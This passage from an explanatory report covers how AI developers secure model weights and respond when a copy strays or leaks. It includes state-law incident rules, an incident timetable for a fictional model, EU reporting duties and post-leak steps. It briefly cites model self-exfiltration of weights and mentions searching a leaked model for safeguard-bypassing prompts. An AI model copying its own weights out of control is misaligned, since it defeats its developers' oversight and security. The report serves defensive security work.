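The laws also let states penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A company whose framework says it keeps a register of every copy can be penalised if it doesn't, while a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" takes a much smaller risk. The laws may therefore encourage vague frameworks, especially while no regulator asks for more detail.

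Illinois's audits could make it harder for developers to rely on vague promises. The engrossed bill gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need and requires them to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with sensitive parts removed. But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules, so an auditor might not ask about a register unless the framework mentions one.

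All three laws treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An earlier New York State Senate text covered theft and "inadvertent release" of weights without requiring an injury, provided the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law adopted California's narrower wording instead. As a result, the states may learn of a leak only after somebody has used the model to hurt people.

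### The first day after a discovery

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 9 November 2026, an engineer tells the security team that she has found a 4-bit version of Heron 2, the fictional model used earlier, in her personal cloud account. She uploaded the half-terabyte copy 400 days ago to debug a script and forgot about it. The team might work to this timetable:

| Time | What the team does |
|---|---|
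| Monday, 9:00–10:00 | Puts one person in charge, pauses synchronisation, records and closes any public link, and stops the company's own logs from expiring |
| 10:00–13:00 | Saves the account's history and list of devices, signs out the other devices, changes the password and fingerprints the files |
| 13:00–18:00 | Looks for further copies and works out how the files left the company |
| Overnight | Replaces exposed passwords, tokens and keys, then deletes the copies it has finished examining |
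| Tuesday | Judges who else may have the weights and decides whether to report the incident |
| By Saturday 14 November | Sends the first report to the AI Office, if the incident is reportable |
| Following weeks | Removes the remaining copies, checks that deleted files have not returned and fixes the route they took |

The team saves the list of devices before signing them out because some services clear the list afterwards. Signing out stops a device from receiving new files, but it usually leaves the old ones in place, so the team has to examine each device. The folder has already synchronised to the engineer's home computer, so the team can compute the fingerprint there without downloading another half terabyte.

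The fingerprint identifies a register entry, or at least the version the copy came from. The access records show who read that version around the time of the upload. The team should also check whether other people used the same route. If one engineer put weights in a personal account because the approved method was slow, some of her colleagues may have done the same.

New encryption keys don't affect the engineer's readable copy, but they can protect the company's other copies if the old keys also leaked. The team then has to re-encrypt those copies with the new keys, because the old keys will open them until it does. It should also search the account for scripts, because people who take a model home to debug it often take the code too, and the code may contain access tokens for the company's servers.

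This timetable depends on the engineer's cooperation. If the team suspects theft, it should preserve the company's logs and end the engineer's access before making contact. Ding downloaded stolen files to his own computer after Google had questioned him. The company's lawyers can ask the storage provider to preserve the account while they seek a court order or contact the police.

The company can rehearse all this with a file of random numbers in a volunteer's personal account. A rehearsal would show, for example, whether anyone on the night shift has the authority to replace a key.

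### Judging who may have the weights

By Tuesday the team knows that the engineer never shared the folder and that the service's log shows no unfamiliar downloads. But the service keeps only 90 days of download history, and the files were there for 400 days, so the log can't rule out an earlier download.

Another problem is that the device list includes a laptop the engineer sold in March. Its 256-gigabyte disk was too small for the whole model but could have held about half of the hundred files. She erased the disk before the sale but doesn't remember how.

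The team can sort its findings into three groups:

- **Contained:** reliable records cover the whole period and show that nobody else obtained the files.
- **Unknown:** the records have gaps, or a device is missing.
- **Lost:** the evidence shows that somebody outside the company has the files.

This case belongs in the second group. The team should act on the worst outcome it considers reasonably likely, which here is that a stranger has part of the model and doesn't know what it is. That possibility justifies tracing the buyer and offering to replace the laptop. It probably doesn't justify a public announcement, because the buyer and everyone else would then learn that the laptop might contain something valuable.

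The company should always tell its senior management about a stray copy. If the weights came from a version trained on a customer's confidential documents, the company should also tell that customer. If the evidence suggests theft, it should also tell the police.

### When a stray copy is a reportable breach

Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Samwald and colleagues count "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as such a breach. They define it as the model itself or an "unauthorised actor" accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage.

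A copy taken by a hacker, or by an employee who had no permission to open the files, clearly meets this definition. A copy that an authorised researcher leaves on another of the company's guarded servers probably doesn't, because although it breaks the company's rules, the weights haven't reached anyone who lacks permission to read them.

The engineer's copy falls between these cases. She had permission to read the weights but not to move them to a personal account, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that makes her an unauthorised actor. A stranger who later obtained the files from the sold laptop would certainly be one, but a very literal reader might still object that the files came from an old laptop instead of "secure storage". The code instructs signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim to reduce serious risks, which favours reporting.

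Reporting is also the safer choice because, under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and signatories must report incidents that they think are reasonably likely to have happened. If the team had complete records showing that nobody else obtained the files, it could more reasonably treat the case as a near miss, the code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't have their own deadline, but signatories take them into account when they assess a model's risks.

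The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can list details as not yet known and leave the full analysis of causes for later.

While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. Suppose it sends the first report on 13 November 2026. Updates are then due by 11 December and 8 January. On 15 January the team recovers the laptop, finds that no weights remain on it and completes its other corrective measures. The company then has 60 days, until 16 March, to send the final report.

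Under the code, an incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the remaining risks. An incident can therefore count as resolved while a stolen copy still exists. This is probably unavoidable, since a company could otherwise never close the case of a public leak.

### What can still be done once weights are public

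If the weights appear on a public website, the speed of the company's response matters most at the start. Suppose someone offers the half-terabyte version of Heron 2 through BitTorrent from a home connection. At the speed assumed earlier, uploading every piece once takes about 11 hours, and until then nobody else can have the whole model. If the company persuades the internet provider to cut the connection before then, it may prevent the leak. From a rented server that uploads 10 gigabits per second, the upload takes less than seven minutes, so the company can't count on having time to intervene.

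After that, takedown requests can still remove the most convenient downloads, though Meta's requests could not remove LLaMA from BitTorrent. The company can give large hosting sites the hashes of the leaked files so that the sites can block exact copies automatically. To identify compressed or fine-tuned versions, the sites would need the statistical tests described earlier. Legal threats have some effect on established businesses, which have reputations and assets to lose if they sell access to a stolen model, but little effect on anonymous users or criminals.

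The company can do more by helping people prepare for misuse. It can confidentially tell the authorities and organisations at risk what the model did well in safety tests, including tests without safeguards. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use its own copy to search widely used programs and report any flaws to the programs' maintainers. If the model can help with biological weapons, the company can tell the authorities which steps it makes easier. These warnings are most useful in the first months, before open models catch up.

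The company should search the leaked model for prompts that get around its safeguards. Related models can share weaknesses, so it should try those prompts on its newer models and fix any problems it finds. It should also replace any passwords or tokens that appeared in the training data, because the leaked model may have memorised them.

The company still has to protect the versions that didn't leak. The code's security commitment ends once a model's parameters are "publicly available for download", which could cover a leak as well as an official release. But if only the 4-bit version has leaked, the 16-bit original, the training checkpoints and any version fine-tuned on confidential documents are still worth stealing.
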